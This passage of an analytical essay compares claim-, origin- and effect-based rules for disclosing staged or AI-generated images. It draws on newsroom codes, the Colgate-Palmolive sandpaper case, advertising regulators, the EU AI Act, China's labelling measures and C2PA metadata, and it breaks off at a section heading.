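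The same contest rules are more flexible about scenes than about files. A photographer may enter a posed portrait or a deliberate re-enactment if the caption discloses any direction given to the people in it. World Press Photo therefore accepts disclosure when a camera recorded an arranged event, but not when software supplied part of the picture. A claim-based rule has no obvious reason to treat the two so differently, because a caption can withdraw either claim. The contest's purpose explains the difference better. The contest rewards photographs as accurate representations "of the scene the photographer witnessed", and a photographer does witness a re-enactment.

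### Synthetic content from outside the newsroom

Editors wrote most codes out of worry about their own photographers, but newsrooms now take much of their material from social media. In autumn 2025, while a government shutdown threatened food aid in the United States, the Fox News website ran a story about benefit recipients threatening to ransack shops. It relied on social media videos, some of them apparently AI-generated. Fox then rewrote the story and its headline, and added a note admitting that the earlier version had not mentioned the apparent use of AI.

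Fox's first version presented the videos as a record of real people's threats, so it made a record claim, probably by mistake. Whether a claim-based rule should penalise such a mistake depends on what the newsroom ought to have known, which the professional codes help establish. AP tells its staff to trace the original source, run a reverse image search, look for similar reports from trusted media, and leave the material out if they have any doubt about its authenticity. Fox's rewritten story was partly about AI videos, and AP would allow a labelled AI image in that kind of story.

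Photojournalism codes do not bind people outside the profession who post altered images. After federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026, a retired general shared an AI-altered picture that replaced the phone in Pretti's hand with a gun. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* notes that several verified videos contradicted the picture, and that one of the agents in it had no head. When genuine footage then emerged of Pretti kicking a light off a federal vehicle 11 days before the shooting, many users baselessly dismissed it as AI. Such doubt strengthens the case for banning synthetic scenes from being published as news, since a newsroom that never publishes them that way can answer the doubt more easily than one that sometimes does with a label.

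Newsroom codes, unlike a claim-based rule, also cover false records that involve no AI. AP requires its staff to label archive pictures as archival, and the dateline on a photograph or video must give the place where the events happened. The first rule would have barred news outlets from reusing an old flood photograph without a date, and the second would have barred a page from presenting a clip from one Philippine province as footage of another.

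### Labels on illustrations, and when editors leave them off

Most codes require disclosure even when an editor uses a picture purely as an illustration, which a consistent claim-based rule would not. The CUNY code requires clear labels on photo illustrations. The *New York Times* requires them on collages, digitally altered photographs and most scenes arranged to illustrate an idea. In its *Special Section* on visual journalism, the American public broadcaster NPR requires both that it be clear to the viewer that a fictional image containing photographs is "an illustration, not an actual event", and that the caption explain this.

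AP's rules depend more on how an image looks than on how it is labeled. Its designers may cut out a politician's head and place it over a company logo, but the result must not look like a photograph. AP also avoids generic photographs that readers could mistake for pictures of the story at hand. The essayist's image of a flooded street in 2100 looks exactly like a photograph, so it would fail AP's test for graphics regardless of what the essay said about it.

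The public editor of the Toronto Star explains that the paper labels constructed images so that readers "clearly understand the image has been constructed". Readers have learned to take realistic pictures in a newspaper as records, and they don't stop doing so when an editor uses one differently. A label also protects trust in the paper's other pictures, since a reader who discovers one unlabeled constructed image may start to doubt the photographs next to it.

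There is a reasonable case against labeling every staged picture, and the codes partly accept it. Readers already know that the food in a recipe column was arranged for the camera, so a label would tell them nothing new. *The Integrity of the Image*, a 2014 survey of newsroom practice for World Press Photo, found that the *New York Times* let editors set up or alter portraits, still lifes and pictures of food or shoes without a photo illustration label. Respondents had no policies for fashion pictures, where the prevailing attitude was that anything goes, but they held nature and sports pictures to roughly the same standard as news. NPR likewise expects viewers to recognize studio shots of actors or prepared food, and adds an explanation only if necessary.

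An editor who commissioned an illustration knows that it is one, and so is badly placed to judge whether that will be obvious to a stranger. In 2018 *Time* put on its cover a composite of President Trump looking down at a crying Honduran girl, to illustrate the separation of migrant families at the border. The meeting plainly never took place, but the girl came from a real news photograph, and the authorities had not separated her from her mother. *Visual Concerns*, a chapter in a University of Arkansas textbook, asks whether all viewers understood the cover as symbolic, and whether it was fair to let some of them believe that Trump's policies had left the girl alone. Even a viewer who recognized the image as a montage could have believed that the authorities had separated her from her mother. A "photo illustration" label would not have corrected that belief, because the error was in what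 the cover implied about a real person.

Editors use the label "photo illustration" to tell readers that a picture is not a record, whether it is a scene with hired models, a collage of old photographs or a computer-made image. Unlike "made with AI", the label depends on the status of the picture and has little to do with the tool. This supports the claim-based approach, at least for the wording of labels. But newsrooms may soon want both kinds of notice. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, published a toolkit for writing newsroom AI policies that lets newsrooms either ban AI images or allow them with disclosure.

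Someone defending a claim-based rule could argue that the codes are consistent with it. Under the broad version of the rule, a setting can imply a record claim, and a news page implies one for almost any realistic picture. The label on a photo illustration would then withdraw that implied claim, and the exceptions for food and fashion would cover the sections where readers expect no record. This reading explains the pattern of the codes quite well. It also means that, inside a news publication, the rule would exempt very few photorealistic illustrations from disclosure, perhaps little more than the still lifes and fashion pictures that editors already leave unlabelled.

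## What advertising law requires of staged demonstrations

Viewers of a commercial, unlike readers of a news page, expect actors, sets and arranged food, and few feel cheated to learn that the family at the breakfast table are strangers to each other. Advertising law therefore has to decide when a staged picture becomes evidence. American regulators and judges argued about this for five years in a case about shaving cream, and considered close equivalents of origin-based, effect-based and claim-based rules.

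### Sand on plexiglass

In late 1959 Colgate-Palmolive advertised its shaving cream Rapid Shave on American television with three one-minute commercials devised by the advertising agency Ted Bates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, describes them in *In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (1961). Two of them starred New York Giants football players with beards "as tough as sandpaper". A hand spread lather over a gritty surface and shaved a clean path through it in one stroke, while an announcer said this was "to prove" the cream's moisturizing power. Then the screen split, and viewers saw the player shaving his cheek beside the hand shaving the sandpaper.

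The gritty surface was a mock-up (a prop that stands in for the real thing in an advertisement) made from a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before a razor could clear it. The announcer did say "soak", but the pauses around the word lasted no more than a second.

The commercials were false because they left out the 80-minute soak, and by the end of the case Colgate no longer disputed this. The long argument was about whether filming the shave on plexiglass would still have been deceptive if Rapid Shave really could shave sandpaper as shown.

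Colgate had a respectable reason for using a substitute, because real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television. Other advertisers had similar trouble with iced tea, which lost its colour on screen, and ice cream, which melted under the studio lights. A mock-up could therefore give viewers a more accurate idea of a product than the product itself.

Rising complaints gave the FTC its own reason to pursue the question. *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!*, a paper on the advertising industry of the period, reports that, according to FTC officials, complaints about television advertising rose from about 20 letters a month to about 1,000 after news broke in 1958 that many quiz shows were rigged.

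### The broad order and the iced tea

The FTC's hearing examiner dismissed the complaint, calling the sandpaper sequence little more than harmless exaggeration. The FTC reversed the decision on 29 December 1961. It found that the commercials had told viewers they could watch the test themselves instead of taking the company's word. It compared the commercials to an advertisement for a slimming remedy with faked before-and-after photographs. Showing that the remedy works would not excuse the photographs, because the seller offered them as proof when they proved nothing.

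The opinion also gave examples of when props are harmless. An actor may sip iced tea in place of whisky, since the actor is not selling whisky. Heated red wine may stand in for coffee in a casual shot, but an advertiser may not show the wine in close-up and invite viewers to judge the coffee by its rich, dark colour. An announcer may wear a blue shirt that looks white on screen, but not point to its whiteness while selling detergent.

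The order issued with the opinion was much broader than these examples. It barred both companies from presenting pictures or demonstrations of any product as "genuine or accurate" when they were not. Since every commercial describes a product's merits, the order covered nearly every undisclosed mock-up. It worked like an origin-based rule, which requires disclosure whenever a substitute is used.

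Colgate and Bates appealed. In *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1962), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the finding about the soaking time but set the order aside. The judges had asked the FTC's lawyer about a hypothetical celebrity who says "I love Lipsom's iced tea" while drinking coloured water. The celebrity does love the tea, and the water looks exactly like the real tea. The lawyer answered that this would still be misconduct because viewers would believe they were seeing tea.

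The judges then considered the reverse case, in which a milk producer knows that its cream looks richer on television than in the jug. Filming the real cream would lead buyers to expect something better than they get, while filming a substitute that comes out the right colour would give them accurate expectations, yet only the substitute would break the FTC's rule. The court concluded that viewers care about what they see on the screen, not how the advertiser produced it. The court's rule was effect-based, but the only harm it counted was a false belief about the product.

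### The narrower order and the blue sheet

The FTC issued a new order on 7 May 1963. It covered advertisers who present a test, experiment or demonstration as "actual proof" of a claim that helps to sell the product, when the test is not genuine and proves nothing because it uses an undisclosed mock-up. The FTC explained that Colgate's offence was telling viewers that they were watching the experiment, and that using a prop was not an offence in itself.

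This order has nearly the same structure as the claim-based rule's three conditions. The mock-up corresponds to the origin condition and "actual proof" to the presentation condition. The requirement that the claim help to sell the product partly covers the reliance condition, but it concerns only reliance by buyers.

The First Circuit rejected this order too, in December 1963. Its opinion, *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), is the most thorough attack on a claim test in the case. The court's main objection was that nobody could tell a demonstration from a display. The judges had asked about an ice cream maker who shows a large, appealing picture of a mock-up that looks just like the real ice cream. The FTC's lawyer now said that this would be fine, arguing that a buyer who found out about a phony test would be "morally disillusioned", while a buyer who found out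 about the mock-up would not care.

The judges could not see a logical difference between the sandpaper and ice cream advertisements. An advertiser shows delicious-looking ice cream to persuade people that its ice cream looks delicious. If Colgate implied "This is real sandpaper", the ice cream maker surely implied "This is our ice cream".

The judges next considered a soap company that shows a bed sheet which looks white on screen but is really blue. They asked whether the sheet illustrates a claim or implies that somebody washed it with the soap, and whether it becomes a test if an actor takes it out of a washing machine. An adult actor may pretend to enjoy a medicine, but viewers might take a small child's smile for a spontaneous reaction. The judges asked how young the child would have to be before the smile counted as a test.

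The court also doubted that a genuine filmed test gives viewers much more assurance than the advertiser's word. Because commercials are recorded in advance, viewers have to trust that the test they see was not a rare success after many failures. If they trust the advertiser about that, they could also trust its claim that the plexiglass behaves like sandpaper.

Film of a razor clearing real sandpaper shows that it happened at least once, which film of a razor clearing sand from plexiglass cannot show. In Colgate's case, the FTC found that one reason for using plexiglass was that real sandpaper needed too long a soak. A crew that had to film the real thing would have found that the claim was false, so the advertiser's word was no substitute for the test.

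The First Circuit proposed its own rule that, unless an advertiser expressly says otherwise, a commercial implies only that the photographic process has introduced "no basic dishonesty" into the picture. In a footnote, the judges accepted that a mock-up might well matter if the advertiser had said "This is an actual unretouched photograph of our ice cream". They were therefore willing to accept something like the strict version of a claim-based rule, in which only stated claims count, but rejected the broad version. The distinction between stated and implied claims fits the facts badly, because Colgate's announcer had said that the cream was going onto "this tough, dry sandpaper".

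### What the Supreme Court decided

On 5 April 1965 the Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit and upheld the 1963 order. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965), Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials had made three representations:

1. Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper.
2. Somebody had carried out an experiment that verified this.
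3. The viewer was seeing that experiment.

Colgate and Bates admitted making the first two claims but denied making the third. The Court held that the FTC could reasonably infer the third claim from the commercials themselves, without surveying viewers. It then assumed for the sake of argument that the first two claims were true, meaning that the cream worked and the company had been honest about it. The third claim was still false, and the Court held that this alone was deceptive.

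The companies argued that buyers care only about the product. Bates asked how there could be an unlawful misrepresentation if the cream did exactly what the picture showed. Warren answered that the law forbids sellers to misrepresent any fact that materially induces people to buy, and that courts had long applied this rule to facts that have no bearing on quality. A seller may not invent a high "original" price, even if the goods are worth what the buyer pays. It also may not pass off reprocessed goods as new, even if they are just as good, or make up a testimonial for a product that deserves one.

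In these cases, Warren wrote, the seller uses a falsehood to overcome a habit of buyers that the seller finds "annoying or irrational". Wanting to see proof is such a habit, and buyers are entitled to it. The fake test was therefore the same kind of wrong as a fake testimonial, because both tell people that they can rely on something besides the seller's word. In a testimonial, that is a celebrity's word. In the sandpaper test, it was the viewer's "own perception of an undisclosed simulation".

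This is the argument from borrowed evidence applied to selling. The main difference is that the Court also required the false claim to be material to a purchase, so the rule depends partly on the claim's effect. The FTC may infer, within reason, that the claim is material, so an advertiser who has told viewers to see for themselves will find it hard to argue that the demonstration didn't influence their purchases.

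Warren's opinion for the Supreme Court answered the First Circuit's concern about commercials that use mashed potatoes in place of ice cream. A commercial may show happy actors eating the potatoes as if they were ice cream, because the potatoes are not offered as extra proof of a claim about the product. But if the commercial invites viewers to see for themselves the ice cream's rich texture and full colour, perhaps beside a rival product, it is deceptive unless the advertiser discloses the potatoes.

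The Court did not analyze the blue sheet, but its test answers much of the question. A sheet on a bed behind a smiling couple is a display, but it becomes proof if the announcer says "look how white it is". An actor silently taking it from a washing machine falls somewhere in between, and the answer there depends partly on what a reasonable viewer would understand. The same is true of the child and the medicine, since few viewers treat an adult actor's smile as evidence of how a medicine tastes, but they might well take a toddler's smile that way.

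Warren accepted that some cases would be doubtful, but he thought it fair that an advertiser who deliberately goes close to the line should bear the risk of crossing it. He also noted that the companies could ask the FTC for advice in advance. This reasoning works well for two large companies under an order, but less well for a disclosure law that applies to everyone who publishes a picture, since most of those people have no lawyer and no regulator to ask.

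The companies also said that it was impractical to tell viewers about a simulation in a short commercial. Warren doubted this, but added that if it were true, television would be unsuited to that type of commercial. An advertiser with a mock-up can still describe the test in words, or call the demonstration a simulation, though it will then persuade fewer people.

### Harlan's objection

Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, dissented in part. He agreed that the commercials were deceptive, but he did not think a mock-up was deceptive by itself. He argues that the proper test "concerns not what goes on in the broadcasting studio" but whether the screen shows an accurate picture of the product and the claims about it (FindLaw).

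Part of the dispute concerned a hypothetical case in which a celebrity really writes a testimonial letter, but the paper will not photograph, so the advertiser films a copy. Warren thought this acceptable because the proof offered is the celebrity's word, which exists and which the copy passes on. He distinguished the sandpaper commercial because it offered viewers the proof of seeing an experiment for themselves, and there was no experiment to see. Harlan replied that an honest advertiser would have carried out a real test, so in both cases the proof exists and viewers see an accurate image of it.

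Warren has the stronger argument. A copied letter contains the same words as the original, and the celebrity can confirm or deny them, but a mock-up of a test shows whatever the advertiser made it show. It matches the real test only if the advertiser was honest and careful, which a viewer of a demonstration hopes not to have to assume.

Harlan's other example is harder to answer. On the television of the time, white cloth looked dingy grey and blue cloth looked sparkling white. Colgate could therefore have misled viewers without trickery by washing a white sheet live in a competitor's detergent, because the clean sheet would have looked dirty on screen. Harlan thought the majority's reasoning favored accuracy in the studio over accuracy on the screen.

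The example shows that a claim-based rule is not enough on its own, as the genuine but misdated flood clip from the Philippines did, but it does not show that the rule is wrong. Warren's opinion does not make a genuine demonstration lawful if it misleads people about the product, and the ordinary ban on misrepresentation would cover the grey sheet. The majority added a second way for an advertisement to be deceptive without removing the first.

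None of the Court's reasoning depends on plexiglass, so it applies easily to generated video. An AI-generated clip of a razor shaving sandpaper is even further from a real test than Colgate's mock-up was, because the razor isn't real either. An insurer that shows an AI-generated flooded street with the line "Would you be ready?" is like the advertiser in the Court's example who films happy actors eating mashed potatoes as ice cream, since neither offers the image as proof of a product claim. A company that sells flood barriers and shows generated water stopping at a doorstep, with the words "watch it hold", is in Colgate's position because it presents the video as proof that its product works.

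### Reviewers and performers who do not exist

Warren's comparison with fake testimonials has become more useful now that software can generate the person giving the testimonial. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews and testimonials that materially misrepresent that the reviewer exists, has used the product, or had the experience described. The rule is claim-based because it applies to false claims about a real person's experience, though the materiality requirement adds an element of effect. It has no origin condition, so it applies equally to a review written by a chatbot and one invented by an employee.

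The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, takes a similar view of AI influencers. One of its vice presidents, quoted in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), points out that an avatar cannot have used a product or felt its benefits. An avatar can therefore read out a price or a list of ingredients, but "it cleared up my skin" is false when the avatar says it about itself. A clear label might remove the implication that a person is speaking, but the advertiser would then have no testimonial.

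New York's disclosure rule depends instead on whether an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who makes an advertisement for goods or services to disclose this conspicuously if they actually know it. A synthetic performer is a figure that is made or modified with generative AI or another software algorithm, is meant to give the impression of a human performance, and could not be recognised by viewers as any particular real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only to translate a human performer's speech, and promotion for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that merely carry the advertisement are not liable.

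Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's synthetic performer disclosure act in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 (Neumann, *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, 2026). The law firm Croke Fairchild stresses in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that the duty to disclose depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it is false or misleading. The rule is therefore origin-based, but it covers only realistic people.

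New York's law gives sharply different results from the Colgate test. An insurer could fill an advertisement with an AI-made flood without a notice in New York, but it would need one if it added a generated homeowner looking out of a window. Warren's opinion allows an advertisement to show happy actors eating mashed potatoes as ice cream without disclosing the potatoes, while New York requires a notice if the ice cream is real but the actors are generated.

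The official justification for the bill, which the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp quotes, is that without notice synthetic performers undermine people's ability to "distill fact from fiction". Viewers already know that the delighted homeowner in a commercial is playing a part, so the notice corrects no belief that would affect a purchase, and it may be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge as a result. The justification is stronger for a generated model in a dress, because shoppers look at the model to see how the cloth hangs on a body. If there was no body, the picture is the same kind of demonstration as the sandpaper. A claim-based rule would require disclosure for the model but not for the homeowner.

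### The European Union's average consumer

The EU's main law on misleading advertising, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is mostly based on effects. It prohibits a misleading practice if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. This test does not depend on how a trader made a picture. The directive also allows obvious exaggeration, such as a cartoon razor slicing through a boulder.

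Colgate's defence could succeed under this law, but it probably would not. The directive forbids traders to mislead consumers about certain matters, including the results and "material features" of tests on the product. A regulator could argue that what a company claims to be shaving is a material feature of a shaving test. The regulator would still have to show that the substitution was likely to affect purchases, whereas the FTC could infer this from the commercial.

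Since a 2019 amendment, the directive has listed false consumer reviews and endorsements among the practices that are always unfair, so a regulator does not have to show that a particular fake review changed anyone's mind. This part of the directive is claim-based and resembles the FTC's rule. Article 50 of the AI Act adds a separate duty to label deep fakes, and the European Commission's guidelines include advertising examples.

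### The British regulator and the robot puppy

The UK has the richest record of decisions on AI-made advertisements. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the industry's advertising codes, has no rule specific to AI. Its 2025 advice, *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, says there is no blanket legal duty to disclose AI. It suggests that advertisers ask whether the audience is likely to be misled without disclosure and, if so, whether disclosure would clarify the advertisement's message or contradict it.

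Labelling an image as AI-generated cannot correct a false claim about the product. The ASA gives the example of an AI-generated picture that shows a cosmetic working better than it does for real users. Even with a label, buyers would still be misled about what the product does. A label can work when the only false impression concerns the content's origin, and the ASA mentions deepfakes used for comedy and influencers who do not exist.

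This is an effect-based approach, and British industry bodies have adopted related ones. The ASA's advice cites a 2023 principle from two trade associations that advertisers should be open about AI that features prominently and is unlikely to be obvious to consumers. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) recommends basing disclosure decisions on risk.

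The closest modern parallel to the sandpaper test is a ruling on a robot dog. According to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*, the ASA on 25 March 2026 upheld 22 complaints about a paid Meta advertisement from a company trading as WiggyDog. The video showed puppies wagging their tails, climbing out of a toy box and licking someone's hand, while a grandmother's voice said the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. The ASA found that the scenes "appeared to be of real and/or AI-generated puppies" and suggested the product was highly lifelike. WiggyDog supplied no evidence that the toy looked or behaved like that, so the ASA held that the advertisement exaggerated and told the company not to repeat it.

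The words "and/or" show that the ASA did not need to know whether AI had made the puppies, because the advertisement misled buyers either way. An origin-based rule would have required nothing if the company had filmed a live puppy, and an "AI-generated" label on the video would not have changed the voice-over's promises. The ruling contains no finding about disclosure. It concerns the first of Warren's three representations, what the product can do, and the ASA could stop there because that claim had no support. The harder case, in which the toy is as good as the video but the video is fake, has not come up. If it did, the ASA's first question would probably lead it to ask whether buyers lost anything, as the First Circuit did.

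STV News' *'Robot puppy' Facebook ad banned* reports that ITV News found a number of products being sold through AI videos, and that customers received items that looked very different.

In another case, a firm trading as Henry's Boots advertised a closing-down sale by a shoemaker who had supposedly worked up to 80 hours a week and was about to shut his workshop. The ASA understood that Henry did not exist and that the pictures of him were AI-generated. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA had seen no evidence that Henry made the boots by hand or that the business was closing, and found the advertisements misleading. Here the pictures did make a record claim, that this man exists and made these boots. The claim was material in Warren's sense, since the sentimental story was a reason to buy. A claim-based rule and an effect-based rule give the same answer in this case, as they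 often will in advertising, because sellers rarely fake evidence that buyers would ignore.

Some rulings concern matters that neither a record claim nor a disclosure would affect. In 2025 the ASA considered a betting company's post featuring an AI-generated version of the England footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2025) explains that the post broke the rule against gambling advertisements with strong appeal to under-18s, and that using AI was no defence because the rule covers "characters" as well as people.

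In September 2026 the ASA ruled against the betting company Midnite over a paid TikTok advertisement featuring an AI-generated man who seemed to be under 25 (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*). The affiliate that made the advertisement argued that the man had no age because he was not real. The ASA instead judged him by his "casual and youthful presentation" (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*). A label disclosing that he was AI-generated would not have made him look older.

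The ASA also holds advertisers responsible for what their tools produce. Its *AI and Deepfakes* cites a ruling against the clothing company Stripe & Stare, in which the company remained primarily responsible for an image even though Google's automated tools had produced the advertisement. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an advertiser has no duty to label if its agency controls the AI. The FTC's 1963 order covered both Colgate and its agency, Bates, but gave Bates a defence if it neither knew nor had reason to know about the mock-up. That defence would have been little help to Bates because it had devised the sandpaper test.

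## The case for labelling by origin, and what C2PA records can say

The Colgate case took years because regulators and judges had to work out what the ad's footage of a razor on plexiglass implied. An origin-based rule would make that work unnecessary.

### Why origin is an attractive trigger

Whether AI made a picture is settled when the picture is made and doesn't change with who publishes it later. The company that runs the generator knows this for certain at the time and can easily record it in the file, without anyone having to interpret the picture.

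This partly answers Barber's worry that officials who cannot tell fakes from recordings will judge by plausibility, and so by their politics. If the file has a mark, they can check that instead. Software can also look for a mark in every file people upload to a social network, whereas deciding whether a post makes a record claim means considering the caption, the page and the likely audience.

A claim-based rule also applies to each publication separately. The essayist who uses the flooded street to introduce a piece about the year 2100 has no duty to disclose, so the picture may go online unlabelled. If a stranger later copies it and posts it as this morning's flood, the stranger ought to disclose but almost certainly won't. A mark added by the generator would still identify the picture as synthetic, provided it survived the copying.

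Marks place very little burden on honest users. A family with AI fakes on its Christmas card doesn't have to do anything, and the card looks the same.

These arguments are good, but they support marks much better than labels. Marks are invisible until somebody checks for them, so they don't take up space and attention every time as labels do. Supporters of a claim-based rule can accept marks on everything, because their rule also depends partly on origin, which somebody has to be able to prove. The disagreement is over whether everything with a mark also needs a label.

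### What the public asks for

People who want labels on all AI content often point to opinion surveys. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 76% of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell.

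People who want to be able to tell whether media is synthetic don't necessarily want a label. A free checking tool would satisfy some of them. Others probably had deceptive pictures in mind when they answered, and a claim-based rule would give them what they want.

Support for disclosure also varies by use. *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI in news?* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) found that only 5% of respondents thought news organisations need not disclose any of the uses on a list. But 32% wanted disclosure when AI edits spelling and grammar, compared with 47% when it writes the text of an article. Although these uses concern text more than pictures, the difference suggests that people care about what the AI did as well as whether it was used, which counts against a rule based only on whether it was used.

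### Marks under the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is an origin-based rule for toolmakers. The European Commission explains that it concerns how content was made, not who made it. Providers must both mark the output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. The detection result must be understandable to people and available when they want to check. A picture that mixes human and AI work still needs a mark, and the duty applies to companies outside the EU if people use their output inside it. Providers do not have to keep a full history of the file.

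Since 2 December the duty has covered older systems as well as new ones, but providers do not have to mark what their systems made before 2 August, so many unmarked AI pictures will continue to circulate lawfully. Jarovsky notes that providers who break the rule now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Even this rule does not depend on origin alone. The Commission leaves out computer code, output that only machines will process, and the intermediate steps of making a film or an advertisement, where only the final version needs a mark. An AI system built into a car's navigation can use less robust marking if its output can't leave the car. A video game that generates scenes during play may need no marks if marking isn't technically feasible and the players know that AI makes the scenes. These allowances are made because there is little risk of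 deceiving anyone, which is the kind of reason that would also justify them under an effect-based rule.

The Code of Practice fills in the technical detail. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way for signatories to show compliance. Its starting point is that no single technique is good enough for most content. Signatories therefore use two layers for pictures, sound and video:

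- **Signed metadata**, a record attached to the file which shows that AI generated or altered the content. It can hold a lot of detail, but it can come off the file.
- **An invisible watermark** in the content itself, which is harder to separate from it.

The combination should survive ordinary handling such as compression, cropping and screenshots and, as far as possible, printing and scanning, or filming a screen. Signatories must try to keep any metadata already in a picture that a user uploads, and their terms of use must forbid tampering with it. They must also offer a free detection tool, with unlimited checks for fact-checkers, news media and researchers.

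For now, each company's watermark may need its own detector, so a fact-checker with a suspicious picture of a flood may have to try several. The European Commission's code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, for instance through a shared service or a public indicator in the file that shows which detector to use. There is no dependable fallback for pictures without a mark. The experts who drafted the code judged that software for recognising AI content from the pixels alone was not yet mature enough.

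The rule has already had effects outside Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reports that the American AI company Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking its Claude models' output worldwide.

### Edits that change the meaning

Article 50(2) does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially alter the material a user puts in or its "semantics", which means roughly what it conveys. On the Commission's reading, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it changes the content in a way that affects "its meaning, style or intent". The guidelines give examples on both sides:

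| What the AI does to a picture or video | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Reduces noise, corrects colours slightly, crops a little | No |
| Removes red-eye or dust spots, blurs faces | No |
| Deletes or obscures a background | No |
| Fills in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio | No |
| Removes, replaces or inserts people or objects in a way that changes the meaning | Yes |
| Changes the shape of someone's body or the colour of their skin | Yes |
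| Darkens or lightens the picture so much that its message changes | Yes |

Under the AI Act, if an AI tool darkened O. J. Simpson's face as *Time*'s artist did, the result would need a mark. But the Act is looser than newsroom codes. The Associated Press does not let its photographers remove red-eye or blur a background, while the Act requires no mark for either edit.

AI changed the picture in every row of the table, so a rule based only on origin would label them all. To tell them apart, the Commission has to compare what each picture conveyed before the edit with what it conveys afterwards. The result often depends on how someone will use the picture. Deleting the background of a staff portrait changes nothing important, but deleting a line of police from behind a protester may change what viewers think happened. Widening a picture with generated pixels is harmless if it shows a mountain,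 but adds people to the crowd if it shows a rally.

The provider's software has to decide on the mark when the edit happens, without knowing the caption, so the safe course is to add one whenever a generative tool has been used. These marks can later lead to misleading labels. In 2024 Meta labelled genuine photographs "Made with AI" because it had found AI signals in their metadata, some of them from minor retouching. After photographers complained, the company changed the label to "AI info". The signals were accurate, but they were a poor basis for telling people that AI had made the picture.

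Article 50(2) is still not a claim-based rule. The exceptions depend on whether the edit changes what the picture shows, not on how a publisher presents it. If a provider's software adds water to a photograph of a dry street, the result needs a mark whether it appears in a news report or a joke. But the exceptions undermine the simplest argument for origin-based rules, that nobody has to interpret the picture. For edited photographs at least, somebody has to interpret it with less information than the eventual publisher will have.

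### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than Article 50(2) because they require visible labels as well as marks. AI services must write an "implicit" label into the file's metadata, which records that AI made the content and identifies the service. Services that could confuse the public, such as face swapping, voice imitation or the generation of realistic scenes, must also add an "explicit" label that users can see or hear.

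Chinese platforms have to check a file's metadata for an implicit label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If only the platform's own detection finds traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users have to declare AI content when they post it, and the measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

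Under the Chinese rules, the generator would label the flooded street, and the editor, the essayist, the insurer and the satirist would all have to declare it when they posted it. This avoids nearly all argument about what a post means. In the EU, where a separate paragraph of Article 50 covers visible labels on deep fakes, a private individual who posted the same picture would have no duty to disclose it.

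China's rule also has exceptions. A service may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, if it has made the user's own labelling duty clear and keeps a record for at least six months. The rule also resembles effect-based rules, because the visible label depends on the risk of confusing the public. Both China and the EU therefore rely partly on judgments about what people might believe.

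### Inside a C2PA manifest

The most developed format for signed metadata is the C2PA manifest, which the standard also calls a Content Credential. It has three main parts, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out:

1. **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as which camera or program made it, what edits followed, and what the picture looked like in miniature.
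2. **A signed list** refers to those assertions and ties them together. C2PA calls this list a "claim", which has nothing to do with a record claim.
3. **The signature** is a cryptographic seal that the signer, often a camera maker or software company, makes with a private key.

One of the assertions contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents of the file. If someone changes the picture without updating the manifest, the code no longer matches the file and verification software reports the mismatch. The software also checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on a list of trusted issuers.

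A valid C2PA manifest shows that a particular signer vouched for its statements about a file, and that nobody has altered either since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, because a signer who lies about where a picture came from can still produce a valid manifest for as long as the trusted issuers tolerate it.

A manifest also contains the file's editing history. The May 2025 version of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, requires this history to begin with the action "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. It also names common edits, including cropping, colour adjustment, dubbing, and placing one picture inside another. The action "unknown" is for cases where the software detects that something happened but can't identify what. Software can also declare that the list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, anyone reading the manifest may assume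 that there were other edits.

When a program edits a file that already has a manifest, it adds a new manifest that points back to the old one. This edit history can have gaps, because using the standard is optional, people can edit with software that doesn't support it, and signers may redact an assertion to protect personal data or a trade secret.

C2PA distinguishes between edits much as Article 50(2) does. It defines an "editorial transformation" as one that alters the content's meaning or intent. The definition excludes noise reduction and sharpening.

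### The source types

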